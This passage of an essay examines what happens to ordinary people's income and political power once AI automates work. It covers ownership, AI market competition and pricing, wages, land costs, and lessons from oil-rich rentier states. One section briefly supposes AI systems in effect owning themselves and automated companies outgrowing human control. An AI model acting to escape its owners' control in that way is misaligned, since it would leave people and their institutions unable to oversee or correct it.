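Owners might keep paying people for things that machines can't supply by definition, such as a painting by a human being. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. Imas and Graelin Mandel ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints that were either unique or one of many copies. Uniqueness raised the value of human-made prints by 44%, but of AI-made prints by only 21%. Imas expects something similar in teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality, where the person is part of what the customer pays for. In the United States, such sectors employ nearly 50 million people.

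The experiment shows that buyers care who made a picture, but not how much of their income they would spend on human work if machines kept offering new things to buy. Trammell, who expects capital eventually to take nearly all income, raises this problem in a comment on the essay. He notes that rich people have long spent more than poor people on performers, yet society, though hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, still spends almost none of its income on them, because inventors kept coming up with other things to want. Imas thinks performers are the wrong comparison. He has in mind jobs like a doctor's, in which machines could do the paperwork and a person would still talk to the patient.

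A small share could still be a decent living. Suppose the owners of the 100 machines hire nurses, teachers and musicians for the equivalent of 2 units a year, and these workers spend their pay on machine-made goods. The owners now consume 3 units of goods and the workers 2, so the machines' growth doesn't change. If the owners always spend the same proportion this way, the workers' income also grows by 15% a year and reaches 33 units after 20 years.

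These workers would be customers again. They would also have some leverage, though as workers rather than as customers, because owners would miss them if they stopped work. But millions of other people with no better job might be willing to replace them. Patel notes that money would keep leaving the human sector, because people in it would buy machine-made goods but machines wouldn't buy coffee from a human barista. Only spending by people who own machines could replace that money.

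### Whether people would still own the machines

Owners don't do well on the lion test themselves. If programs run the companies, the owners take 5 units a year and give nothing back. A company without owners could grow by 20% a year, compared with 15% for a company with them. If the two started out equal, the one without owners would have 70% of their combined machines after 20 years. cousin_it expects some companies to have a few people in charge and others to have none, with competition making them all behave alike.

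A commenter under the post imagined robots building yachts directly for billionaires. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the robots would build yachts for other robots, with "no need for inconvenient human billionaires". Nesov also doubted that people would survive on the edges of such an economy, since there would be no biosphere left for them to live in. Nesov doesn't argue for this at length, but the other writers give some reasons to take the doubt about the billionaires seriously.

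Alexander was optimistic because he thought people would remain the "stockholders of last resort". Human money has to start the first company, so the chain of ownership should end with people, however many companies own one another. But he also saw that these shareholders could lose control. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from its human shareholders, and each layer slightly misjudges what the next one wants, the mine may end up doing something no shareholder would have chosen. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast and complex for people to supervise closely, and suggest that some AI systems might in effect own themselves. Byrnes writes that economics courses prove that trading is better than isolation, but that killing people and taking their property is sometimes more profitable than either.

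Shareholders receive dividends from an automated company because courts and police enforce their claim. A state could ban companies without human owners, which would stop them from outgrowing human-owned companies inside its borders. So the owners of a fully automated economy may not need customers, but they do need someone to protect their property from other people and perhaps from the machines. The same law would protect a retired teacher with ten shares, as long as whoever enforced it chose to treat large and small owners alike.

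### Which owners would still need customers

The claim that owners need the public's spending is wrong as a general rule. If machines made everything, including more machines, the AI executives to whom Robert Reich appeals could do without that spending.

Reich's claim is much stronger in 2026, when people still work in every supply chain and do most of the buying. It will also remain true of some owners longer than of others. A maker of mining robots can switch from human customers to automated ones without changing its product, but a supermarket chain's shops, warehouses and brands are worth very little without shoppers. The chain's shareholders could sell their shares and buy into the robot company, but they would get a poor price once investors expected the public to run out of money. These owners have good reason to support payments to the public, though their money and influence would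 shrink as their sales fell.

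## Competition between AI companies and what it does for people with little income

Owners might still sell to the public even if they don't need its money. If one billionaire cares only about rockets, a retired cleaner can still get a washing machine as long as some other company can make a little money by selling her one.

People who expect competition between AI companies to help those with little income make three claims. The first is that rivals will cut their prices towards cost, so a small income will buy more. The second is that no owner will be able to withhold goods from people for long, because somebody else will sell them. The third is that cheap AI will let people make things for themselves and one another. The first two claims depend on AI companies remaining rivals.

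### Why AI may or may not end up in a few hands

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI could become a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Training a leading model is expensive, but answering one more question with it is cheap, so a second company repeats the large expense for little benefit. If the two compete until each charges only the cost of answering, neither earns back what it spent on training. Narechania and Sitaraman also expect the leader to collect data from its users, use it to improve its model, and so attract more users.

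Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, arguing that training costs are small compared with the market. Their rough figures are $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it and more than $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, one company would spend $6 billion to serve the market, and two companies sharing it would spend $7 billion between them. The second training run is in a sense a waste, but customers pay more than enough to cover it.

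Followers also spend much less than leaders. The cost of training a model to a given standard has halved about every eight months. Each further improvement also takes far more computing than the last, so a company can save most of the money by training a model slightly worse than the best. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million, though that figure excludes the research behind the model.

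Goldstein and Salib think user data now matters little. Companies improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This depends more on good problems than on users. But they say user data might matter again if AI had to learn a trade such as electrical work by directing people on the job.

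So far the evidence mostly favours them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best proprietary models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that the leading labs may have reached these scores sooner with models they kept private.

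Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of the companies' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index for AI services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, about what five equal companies would produce. Du calls this moderately concentrated, but under US regulators' 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is "highly concentrated". The top four companies still had 81% of the market.

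The followers may also have had help that won't last. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models with the House's select committee on China, reports that leading Chinese developers run heavy losses with support from state funds and subsidised computing. It also reports that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. If the subsidies or the copying stopped, the 93 days might lengthen, though falling training costs would still help the followers.

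### How much cheaper AI has become

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

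The cost fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until rivals and better technology bring the price down.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall. After adjusting list prices across the whole market for how capable the models were, Zhu found that prices fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no drop in the last six months. The price of any one model hardly changes, and buyers gain when a new model offers more for about the same money. Zhu's data don't establish that the price of a completed task fell, but they cover too few models to test the 13-fold figure.

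Someone with little money will buy the cheapest model that does the job, so Roodman and Bye's figure is probably more accurate for that person. This fits Du's finding that the prices of cheap and mid-range models halved every 1.1 to 1.6 years, while those of the most expensive models showed almost no trend. Poor customers can therefore get last year's AI for very little, though the newest stays expensive.

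Businesses are paying less too. Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication* that an index of what customers pay per million tokens, the fragments of text AI companies charge for, had fallen 54% by October from its peak in late May. The drop came partly from customers switching to open-weight models and partly from price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) thinks open models threaten the leading labs less than they seem to, because the labs' own models also keep getting cheaper at any given level of ability.

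Still, many users keep paying several times the price of an open model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) takes this as a sign that switching is costly. Some of the low prices may also be temporary. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies have been using investors' money to sell at a loss, which makes the technology look cheaper than it is. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its list price for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times its old level, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records as the first such rise for an open model.

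Cheap AI can lower the price of bread only by cutting the costs of the work it takes over. If office work makes up 20% of the cost of a loaf and AI does it for free, competition can lower the price by about 20%. The rest of the cost is grain, ovens, fuel, rent and delivery. Robots would have to become cheap as well for the price to drop further.

### What cheaper AI does to wages

Cheap AI has a drawback for people who still earn a wage, because it can push that wage down. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which people build the AI. Some workers, such as customer service staff, do tasks that AI can also do. Others, such as engineers, can either build AI or do useful work elsewhere. The price of AI limits what companies will pay the replaceable workers, so when AI companies compete by cutting prices, these workers' wages fall too. A monopolist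 would keep the price of AI higher, which would also keep their wages higher.

The size of the effect is easiest to see in numbers. In the simplest version of the model:

output = √((replaceable workers + AI) × engineers not building AI)

Suppose there are 1,000 replaceable workers and 1,000 engineers, and each engineer who builds AI can supply enough to do the work of four replaceable workers.

| | Before AI | Competing AI companies | One AI company |
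|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers building AI | 0 | 375 | 178 |
| Output | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,186 |
| Replaceable workers' total pay | 500 | 250 | 347 |
| Engineers' total pay | 500 | 1,000 | 721 |
| AI company's profit | 0 | 0 | 118 |

The model measures pay in goods, so these figures already include the benefit of lower prices. Under competition, the replaceable workers can buy half as much as before, although the economy produces 25% more. The monopolist supplies less AI to keep the price high, which leaves these workers better off than under competition but makes the economy as a whole poorer.

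A government could make up their loss. With competing companies it would have to take 250 from the engineers, who would keep 750, still more than they started with. With a monopolist the shortfall is only 153, but the company's entire profit wouldn't cover it. In this setup the profit becomes large enough only when an engineer can supply AI worth about 5.9 replaceable workers. If the government took half the profit and got the rest of the 153 from the engineers, the engineers would keep 627.

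Jackson and Kanik therefore find that all workers can do better under competition if the government redistributes. Without redistribution, replaceable workers are better off with a monopoly. The government could also get the same results as competition by capping the price of AI or by taxing away all of the monopolist's profit. The tax works only because Jackson and Kanik assume that a company left with no profit will choose to produce as much as competing firms would, which a real company might not do.

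Somebody who lives on a pension or a benefit has no wage to lose, and so gains when prices fall. But competition also pushes companies to automate more than is good for their profits, as the seven-firm model showed, so fewer people may earn a wage.

### Cheap goods and expensive land

Competition lowers the price of things that companies can make more of, but nobody can make more land, and new power stations take years to build. AI companies also compete with one another to buy land and energy. Jackson and Kanik note that when AI production uses scarce inputs such as these, part of the gain from AI goes to whoever owns them.

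Suppose that manufactured goods become 90% cheaper while land and energy become five times as expensive. The fivefold rise is only an assumption, and Byrnes expects few lasting shortages. A household with an income of $1,000 a month might previously have spent $600 on manufactured goods and $400 on land and energy, including the land under its flat and the fuel used to produce its food. Those goods would now cost $60, and the land and energy would cost $2,000. If the household kept buying the same goods, it would have $940 left, enough for 47% of the land and energy it used before.

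What matters is how the household divided its spending. If *s* is the share that went to land and energy, then:

new cost of the old purchases = old cost × (0.1 × (1 − s) + 5 × s)

The new cost is lower than the old one only if *s* is below about 18%.

| Share spent on land and energy | Income now | Cost of old purchases | Part of them it can afford | Part it could afford if only goods changed in price |
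|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | $590 | 169% | 526% |
| 40% | $1,000 | $2,060 | 49% | 217% |
| 40% | $0 | $2,060 | 0% | 0% |

The household in the second row could adapt. Insulation and efficient heaters would be cheap because they are manufactured goods. If the household halved its use of land and energy, its bill would be about $1,060.

None of this helps the household in the last row, because competition makes companies serve people who can pay, without giving anybody the money to do so. The household would get nothing even if goods became 99.99% cheaper, since no company would earn anything by giving it a saucepan. Companies do give some things away, including AI models, but they usually expect to earn the money back from advertisers or later sales, and both depend on somebody eventually paying.

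A charity or a government could now supply the $600 of goods for $60. But supplying everything the household used to buy would cost more than twice as much as before, nearly all of it for land and energy.

### Whether another company will always sell

The claim that no owner can withhold goods for long is strongest when the owner is acting out of spite. Butterick fears that AI companies could cut off their critics. If one tried, the critics could switch to a competitor or download an open model, and no company could take back the downloaded copy.

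Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash (a delivery company) and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor) already use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, Airbnb could keep using the ones it has.

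Switching can be slow, however. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model it had built into a larger system. Governments can also block access to models that companies would willingly supply. The two House committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and notes that some Chinese developers' new licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

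Competition offers much less protection against indifference. If companies can earn more by using scarce energy in a data centre than in a factory that makes saucepans for poor customers, all the rivals will choose the data centre, even without conspiring.

Competition between sellers also doesn't help people get an AI that isn't for sale. If a lab kept its best model for its own use, other people would have to wait until a rival built one as good and decided to sell it.

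### Making things without the owners

If no company will sell to people with little money, they may be able to build or run AI models themselves. Mozilla reports that farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone, without a signal. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built its own speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. More capable models need more equipment. On the capability index that Mozilla uses, the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below it.

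These gains don't depend on any company's goodwill. But the cassava farmer already has a field, while a person without land could get excellent instructions for growing cassava and have nowhere to plant it. Computing also costs money, and the developers in Mozilla's survey named this cost more often than any other obstacle to using open models.

People could also trade with one another. A barber and a gardener whom no company will employ can still swap haircuts for vegetables. In principle, the people left out of the automated economy could keep working for one another and live about as well as they do now.

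Land is again the problem, because the gardener's landlord wants to be paid in money that is good outside the neighbourhood, and will want five times the old rent if a data centre would pay that much. The plan could work for people who own their land and tools, at least as long as the law protects their ownership. Goldstein and Salib mention a more hopeful prediction, that AI will favour small businesses by letting people start one with less capital and fewer workers. That would help people sell things, but they would still need customers with money.

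If people with little income produced goods for themselves, they would depend less on owners but gain no leverage over them. A carmaker loses nothing when people who could never have afforded its cars start growing their own vegetables.

### Less profit to tax

People with no income therefore need somebody to give them money or goods. Competition shrinks the profits of AI companies, which look like an obvious source of that help. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which world output grows from $110 trillion to $672 trillion by 2045. In that future, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds their profit margin to 1%, like that of an American grocery store, so each makes a profit of $100 billion.

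If governments took all of that, they would have $400 billion, or a little over $40 a year for each person in the world. If the four companies kept 30% of the same revenue, their profits would be about $1,300 per person. Both amounts are small compared with world output of roughly $72,000 per person.

Some of this pressure may already be affecting the industry. Phillips reports that American businesses' spending on tokens was flat in August and September 2026, although they were using more tokens. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a common fear that open models will turn AI into a commodity, which they say would be disastrous for the leading labs' margins.

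Some of the missing profit goes to customers through lower prices. Goldstein and Salib warn that the rest could go to a company elsewhere in the supply chain that faces less competition, such as ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, or the chip manufacturer TSMC. Landowners and power companies may get a share too.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models AI companies that charge smaller markups when rivals can enter the market easily. It treats competition policy and taxation as alternative ways to target the same excess profit. The choice between them should matter a great deal to people with no income, even if customers are indifferent, because lower prices help only people who can pay, whereas a government can give tax revenue to anyone. The government could still tax land or spending after competition had reduced the AI companies' profits, but it would have to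 collect from millions of landowners and shoppers instead of four companies.

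## Oil states, whose revenue does not depend on their people

A government could tax AI companies, land or spending after most people had stopped earning, but it would also need a reason to spend the money on those people. Some governments already get most of their revenue from selling oil, which depends little on their people's work. States that rely on a resource in this way, instead of taxing their people's work, are called rentier states. They provide some of the best evidence of how governments behave when they don't need taxpayers.

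Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, predict that AI able to replace most workers would put states and large companies everywhere in a position similar to that of oil states. They think these institutions look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money, and people can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. Software companies pay programmers well and serve them free meals because they could otherwise join a competitor. Governments build schools, roads and courts because these make citizens more productive, which raises tax revenue. If AI did the work, this spending would bring no return, and Drago and Laine expect it to stop. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the state would have no incentive to fund the schools.

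The intelligence curse is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75% of the Saudi government's. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine suggest that it would be a warning sign if other governments came to depend on AI companies to a similar extent. For comparison, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

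### What a government earns from schooling

Suppose schooling costs the government 10 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by 40. With a 30% tax on earnings, the government gets 12 back and is 2 better off. If machines can do most of what the pupil learns, the same schooling might raise earnings by only 10. The government then gets 3 back and loses 7. In general:

government's gain = tax rate × rise in earnings − cost of schooling

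| | Rise in earnings | Tax received | Government's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state, 30% tax | 40 | 12 | 2 |
| Ordinary state, break-even point | 33.3 | 10 | 0 |
| State with labour-replacing AI, 30% tax | 10 | 3 | −7 |
| Oil state that doesn't tax earnings | 40 | 0 | −10 |

A government that cared only about revenue would also turn down some schooling that was good for the country. If schooling cost 10 and raised earnings by 20, the country would gain, but the government would get back only 6.

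Oil alone doesn't change this calculation, because the 2 from schooling comes on top of the oil money and a greedy ruler would want both. Drago and Laine's question, "Why ask your people for money when you can get it from the ground?", therefore doesn't by itself explain why an oil state would neglect its schools.

The state may not tax earnings, as in the last row, or the ruler may fear educated people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) describes theories in which rulers with oil hold back public services because healthier, better educated citizens are more able to challenge them. Suppose the schooling raises the ruler's chance of losing power by half a percentage point. If being in power is worth 100 to the ruler, the expected loss is 0.5, which is less than the gain of 2. If oil makes power worth 1,000, the expected loss is 5, and the ruler doesn't build the school.

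AI would weaken the case for schooling more directly than oil does. People in an oil state can still learn to do valuable work, so if the oil ran out, the government could educate and tax them. If AI made people's work nearly worthless, no government could rely on that option. Drago and Laine add that AI, unlike oil, doesn't run out.

The sum also leaves out their second reason for looking after people. Democracies spend heavily on pensions and medical care for retired people, who will never repay the cost in taxes but do vote. So a government can have a strong reason to spend money on people who bring in no revenue, as long as those people can still remove it from office.

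### How oil money can free a ruler from taxpayers

The modern idea of the rentier state goes back to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, summarised in Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. Mahdavy wrote about states that receive large payments directly from foreigners. Such a government can grow without taxing its citizens, which makes it more independent of them. It can also use the money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers reversed the American Revolution's slogan to "no representation without taxation".

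Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, made the definition stricter. The money must come mainly from abroad and go mainly to the government, and only a few people may take part in producing it. The Arab oil states of the 1980s fitted this definition well. Oil supplied more than 90% of their governments' revenue, while only 2% to 3% of the workforce produced and distributed the oil wealth. Giacomo Luciani, who edited a book on rentier states with Beblawi, contrasted such "allocative" states, which mainly hand out money, with productive states.

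Kuwait was probably the first Gulf state to hand out its oil money widely. In the early 1950s its ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, had the government buy land from prominent families at prices largely unrelated to its market value. Later, nearly any citizen who wanted a government job could get one. According to Beblawi, civil servants usually thought their main duty was to be in the office during working hours. Citizens could also earn money by sponsoring foreigners, who needed a local name to run a business and paid the sponsor a share of the proceeds. When the government set aside shares in new companies for every Kuwaiti, people who didn't want theirs sold the right to buy them.

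These citizens had money to spend while doing little work that the state needed. But Beblawi thinks this came with less political influence, because people who pay virtually no tax demand much less say in government. The ruler gave out the benefits as favours and had no need to negotiate a budget with taxpayers.

### Whether oil makes countries less democratic

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored governments from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured fuel exports as a share of each country's economy five years earlier. He also allowed for other influences on democracy, including average income, religion and how democratic the country had been before.

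Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In 1995, fuel exports were worth 46% of Kuwait's GDP, and Ross estimated that reliance on this scale lowers a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points. Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many more people and most of the money goes to them.

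The estimated damage was greater in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year. Its score falls by 0.93 if its average income was $800, but by only 0.16 if its average income was $8,000, because the same oil is a much smaller part of the richer country's economy.

Ross found modest support for the idea that paying taxes gives people power over their rulers. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and goods were more democratic, and allowing for this shrank the estimated effect of oil on democracy by 17%. But the effect of taxes disappeared when Ross looked two or three years later.

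Comparing different countries can be misleading. Saudi Arabia is less democratic than Denmark, but it was a monarchy before it had oil. One way to avoid this problem is to compare each country only with itself at other times, a method called fixed effects. Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used this method.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) built a much longer dataset, from 1800 to 2006, to make this kind of comparison. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose, 19 seemed to become more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. They also used fixed effects on 163 countries and again found no curse. If anything, oil income went with slightly more democracy.

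*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and argued that including the first 175 years obscured what happened in the last 30. Nobody produced any oil before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four countries produced more than $100 worth per person. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalised their oil industries or forced the companies to accept new terms. One study the paper cites puts governments' share of oil profits at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974.

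From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as countries that produced over $500 of oil per person.

Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo judged the 53 countries without comparing them with countries that had no oil. Many of the 53 became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more, so these gains are not good evidence against a curse.

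The reply is convincing about the date, but less so about the size of the effect, which it does not estimate very precisely. In one of its models, which uses fixed effects, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the curse is assumed to start after 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is assumed to start after 1984.

Smith and Waldner think any curse is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Ross's results partly support this. His estimate of oil's effect shrank by about 60% when he controlled for whatever else was distinctive about the peninsula, though it remained significant. Smith and Waldner also argue that the small Gulf monarchies are misleading because of survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from looking only at cases that lasted. If a tiny sheikhdom without oil would have been absorbed by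 a neighbour, the sample can't include it as evidence that such states would have been monarchies even without oil.

Elsewhere the record is mixed. Indonesia and Mexico were long-standing dictatorships with plenty of oil, and both became democracies. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning showing that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. Guyana recently found a great deal of oil, and Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that the discovery has not fundamentally changed its politics.

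Schmoll and Swenson acknowledge in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that hundreds of studies have not produced a consensus, but they see substantial evidence for the narrower claim that large oil wealth makes authoritarian governments more stable. Andersen and Ross cite studies in which oil keeps dictatorships in place but has no average effect on democracies. If AI income worked the same way, it would mainly harm people who already live under a dictatorship.

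### What happens when the oil runs down

If rulers give people less say because they don't need to tax them, people should gain influence when oil revenue falls. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) looked at 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic than before.

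Since many countries became more democratic in this period, Andersen and colleagues also compared each country with the general trend among the 36. Fifteen years after the peak, the average country's score was about 9 points above the trend on a 100-point scale. For countries that peaked after 1980, when governments were collecting most of the profits, the gain was about 13 points. It was about 20 points for the larger producers among them, though there were only six.

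The timing is some of the best evidence for the theory, because the scores had not been rising relative to the trend before the peak. Protests for democracy increased soon after the peak, and government revenue fell by about 10% of GDP over ten years. But rulers may have given way because they had become weaker, not because they needed taxpayers, since a government with less money has less to spend on soldiers, police and favours. A government living on AI companies' growing profits would not need taxpayers or run short of money.

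### Four places with oil money

From 1995 to 2014, Equatorial Guinea and Oman both had oil and gas income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year. Each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s, when both countries were desperately poor. In Oman, Sultan Qaboos expanded public services quickly. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang's small circle kept the money, and most people remained very poor. Deaths of young children fell from 263 to 109 per thousand, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

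Norway saved much of its oil money in a public fund. In 2025 the fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. A 3% annual return would pay each Norwegian about $9,000 a year, so even this fund couldn't replace most people's wages.

Alaskans voted in 1976 to put part of the state's oil income into a permanent fund. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and in 1982 began paying the yearly dividend that Scott Santens cites. The dividend became so popular that in 1999 about 83% of voters opposed letting the government spend some of the fund's earnings on other things. But after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 payment by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut in 2017. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the fund, but the legislature has to approve each dividend, and the governor can veto it.

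Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election for governor of Alaska after promising full dividends, but legislators kept paying less than the old formula called for. They had to weigh larger dividends against public services and new taxes. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, when a dollar bought more than three times as much.

| | Government when the oil money arrived | What the public received | What protects it |
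|---|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea | Dictatorship | Very little | Nothing |
| Oman | Monarchy | Rapidly improving public services | The ruler's fear of unrest, and habit |
| Norway | Stable democracy | Public services and a very large fund | Elections, courts and a capable civil service |
| Alaska | Elected state government | A yearly dividend and no income tax | Elections, and a constitution that covers the fund but not the dividend |

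### Why some governments shared the money

A small population makes sharing much easier. Oil worth $20 billion a year comes to $20,000 each for a million citizens, but only $200 each for a hundred million. Population size can't explain the difference between Equatorial Guinea and Oman, though, because they had about the same oil income per person and Equatorial Guinea has fewer people.

Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to an organised movement that threatened to overthrow the government, and find that other oil states also expanded schooling after such threats. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that a ruler can prevent conflict by handing over a large part of the oil money, but can trigger it by handing over only a small part.

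Taking away a welfare system is risky for a government because it gives opponents a cause to unite around. Eibl and Hertog therefore expect such systems to outlast the threats that produced them. Drago and Laine are less confident, and think a regime that had bought people off could always go back to repression. Several Gulf governments have introduced new taxes and cut subsidies in recent years, so citizens can end up with less even where the system survives.

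Norway had the advantage of already being a democracy when it found oil. It had been a stable one since independence in 1905, with little corruption and a press that watched the government closely. Drago and Laine also rely on Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy*, which finds that the effect of oil differs from country to country. In Drago and Laine's summary, most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

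This is encouraging for rich democracies, but Norway's government never stopped depending on its people for revenue. If oil supplies 30% of that revenue, much of the other 70% comes from taxes on people who work and spend. In Ross's figures for 1995, Norway's fuel exports were 13% of GDP, less than a third of Kuwait's level. Norway's example shows that a democracy can manage a large windfall honestly while most adults have jobs, but it can't show whether the democracy would last if those jobs disappeared.

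The same is true of Alaska, where employers still need workers. Alaskans could also vote, and their politicians cared what they thought about the dividend. But neither the votes nor the law guaranteed its size, because Alaskans also wanted the money for other things.

Kuwait is a closer parallel to a society where machines do the work, since the state gave its citizens a good living without needing most of them to work. Drago and Laine's argument is therefore too strong if it means that a government that doesn't need its people's work will always abandon them, though Equatorial Guinea shows that it may.

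### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Gulf states rely on foreigners for much of their work, and in Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates foreigners make up most of the workforce. They put up the buildings, drive the lorries and nurse the sick, but they have little leverage. A worker whose right to stay depends on a sponsor risks deportation by going on strike, and plenty of people in poorer countries would take the job.

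Many citizens of these oil states live well even though the economy could manage without their work. It does depend on the work of many foreigners, who have little power. The difference lies largely in citizenship. AI could create a similar division. If most of the profits from AI went to companies in a few countries, those countries' governments might support their own citizens and ignore everybody else.

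Oil states also need buyers. Much of their oil goes to economies where people drive to work, take holidays and buy goods that arrive by ship, so the oil money comes from human work in other countries. Similarly, Beblawi made foreign income part of the definition because income from a domestic resource can't last without a vigorous productive economy at home to pay it. A country whose AI companies sold mainly to foreign employers would resemble an oil state. If every country automated, they couldn't all live on sales to economies that still ran on human work.

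The system wouldn't necessarily collapse, since automated companies could buy from one another, as in the example of the 100 machines. But no oil state has been in such a world, so we can't learn from oil states what governments would do in one.

It also matters who receives the money first. Oil usually belongs to the state, but private companies own most AI. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did little political harm while foreign companies kept much of the profit, and began to strengthen dictators once governments collected it. Unlike a rentier state, a government that failed to tax AI companies would run short of money as wages disappeared, and might depend on the companies for help.

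The outlook is better in one way than in an oil state, which has to buy food, medicines and doctors' time with its oil money. Capable machines could supply many of these things directly and cheaply. A selfish ruler would need a strong reason to spend 20% of the government's income on looking after everyone, but habit or mild goodwill might be enough if it took only 1%. Land and energy could still be expensive, for the reasons given earlier. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine accept that abundance could keep people comfortable even if they had lost their power. They don't trust it to last, because greed and competition between states have no natural stopping point. A government that spent its AI revenue on its people might worry about falling behind one that spent everything on more AI.

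The Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla has argued that the Gulf states' economies are already "post-oil and post-rentier", while the Belfer Center (2026) calls the change to a productive economy "a distant dream". Either way, oil can run out or lose its value, so these governments have a reason to plan for a time when they will need their people's work. A government funded by AI would have much less reason to do so.

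Finally, oil money alone doesn't defend a country. Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, and Kuwait's rulers got it back the next year because the United States and its allies sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Kuwait could help pay for the war but couldn't have won it alone. Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to replace people in armies and government offices as well as in the economy. A state that had replaced its people in all these roles could do without foreign protectors and soldiers of its own, which no oil state has ever managed.

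## Mass armies, the threat of revolt and the vote

A state that can make owners pay taxes is useful to ordinary people only if it answers to them. In rich democracies it does so mainly because they can vote. But in early nineteenth-century Britain, for example, only a small and fairly wealthy minority could vote, and they had good reason to expect that poorer voters would tax them. The most relevant explanations for why elites still extended the vote are that they feared revolution and that their governments came to need millions of soldiers. AI could remove both pressures.

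### Votes to prevent a revolution

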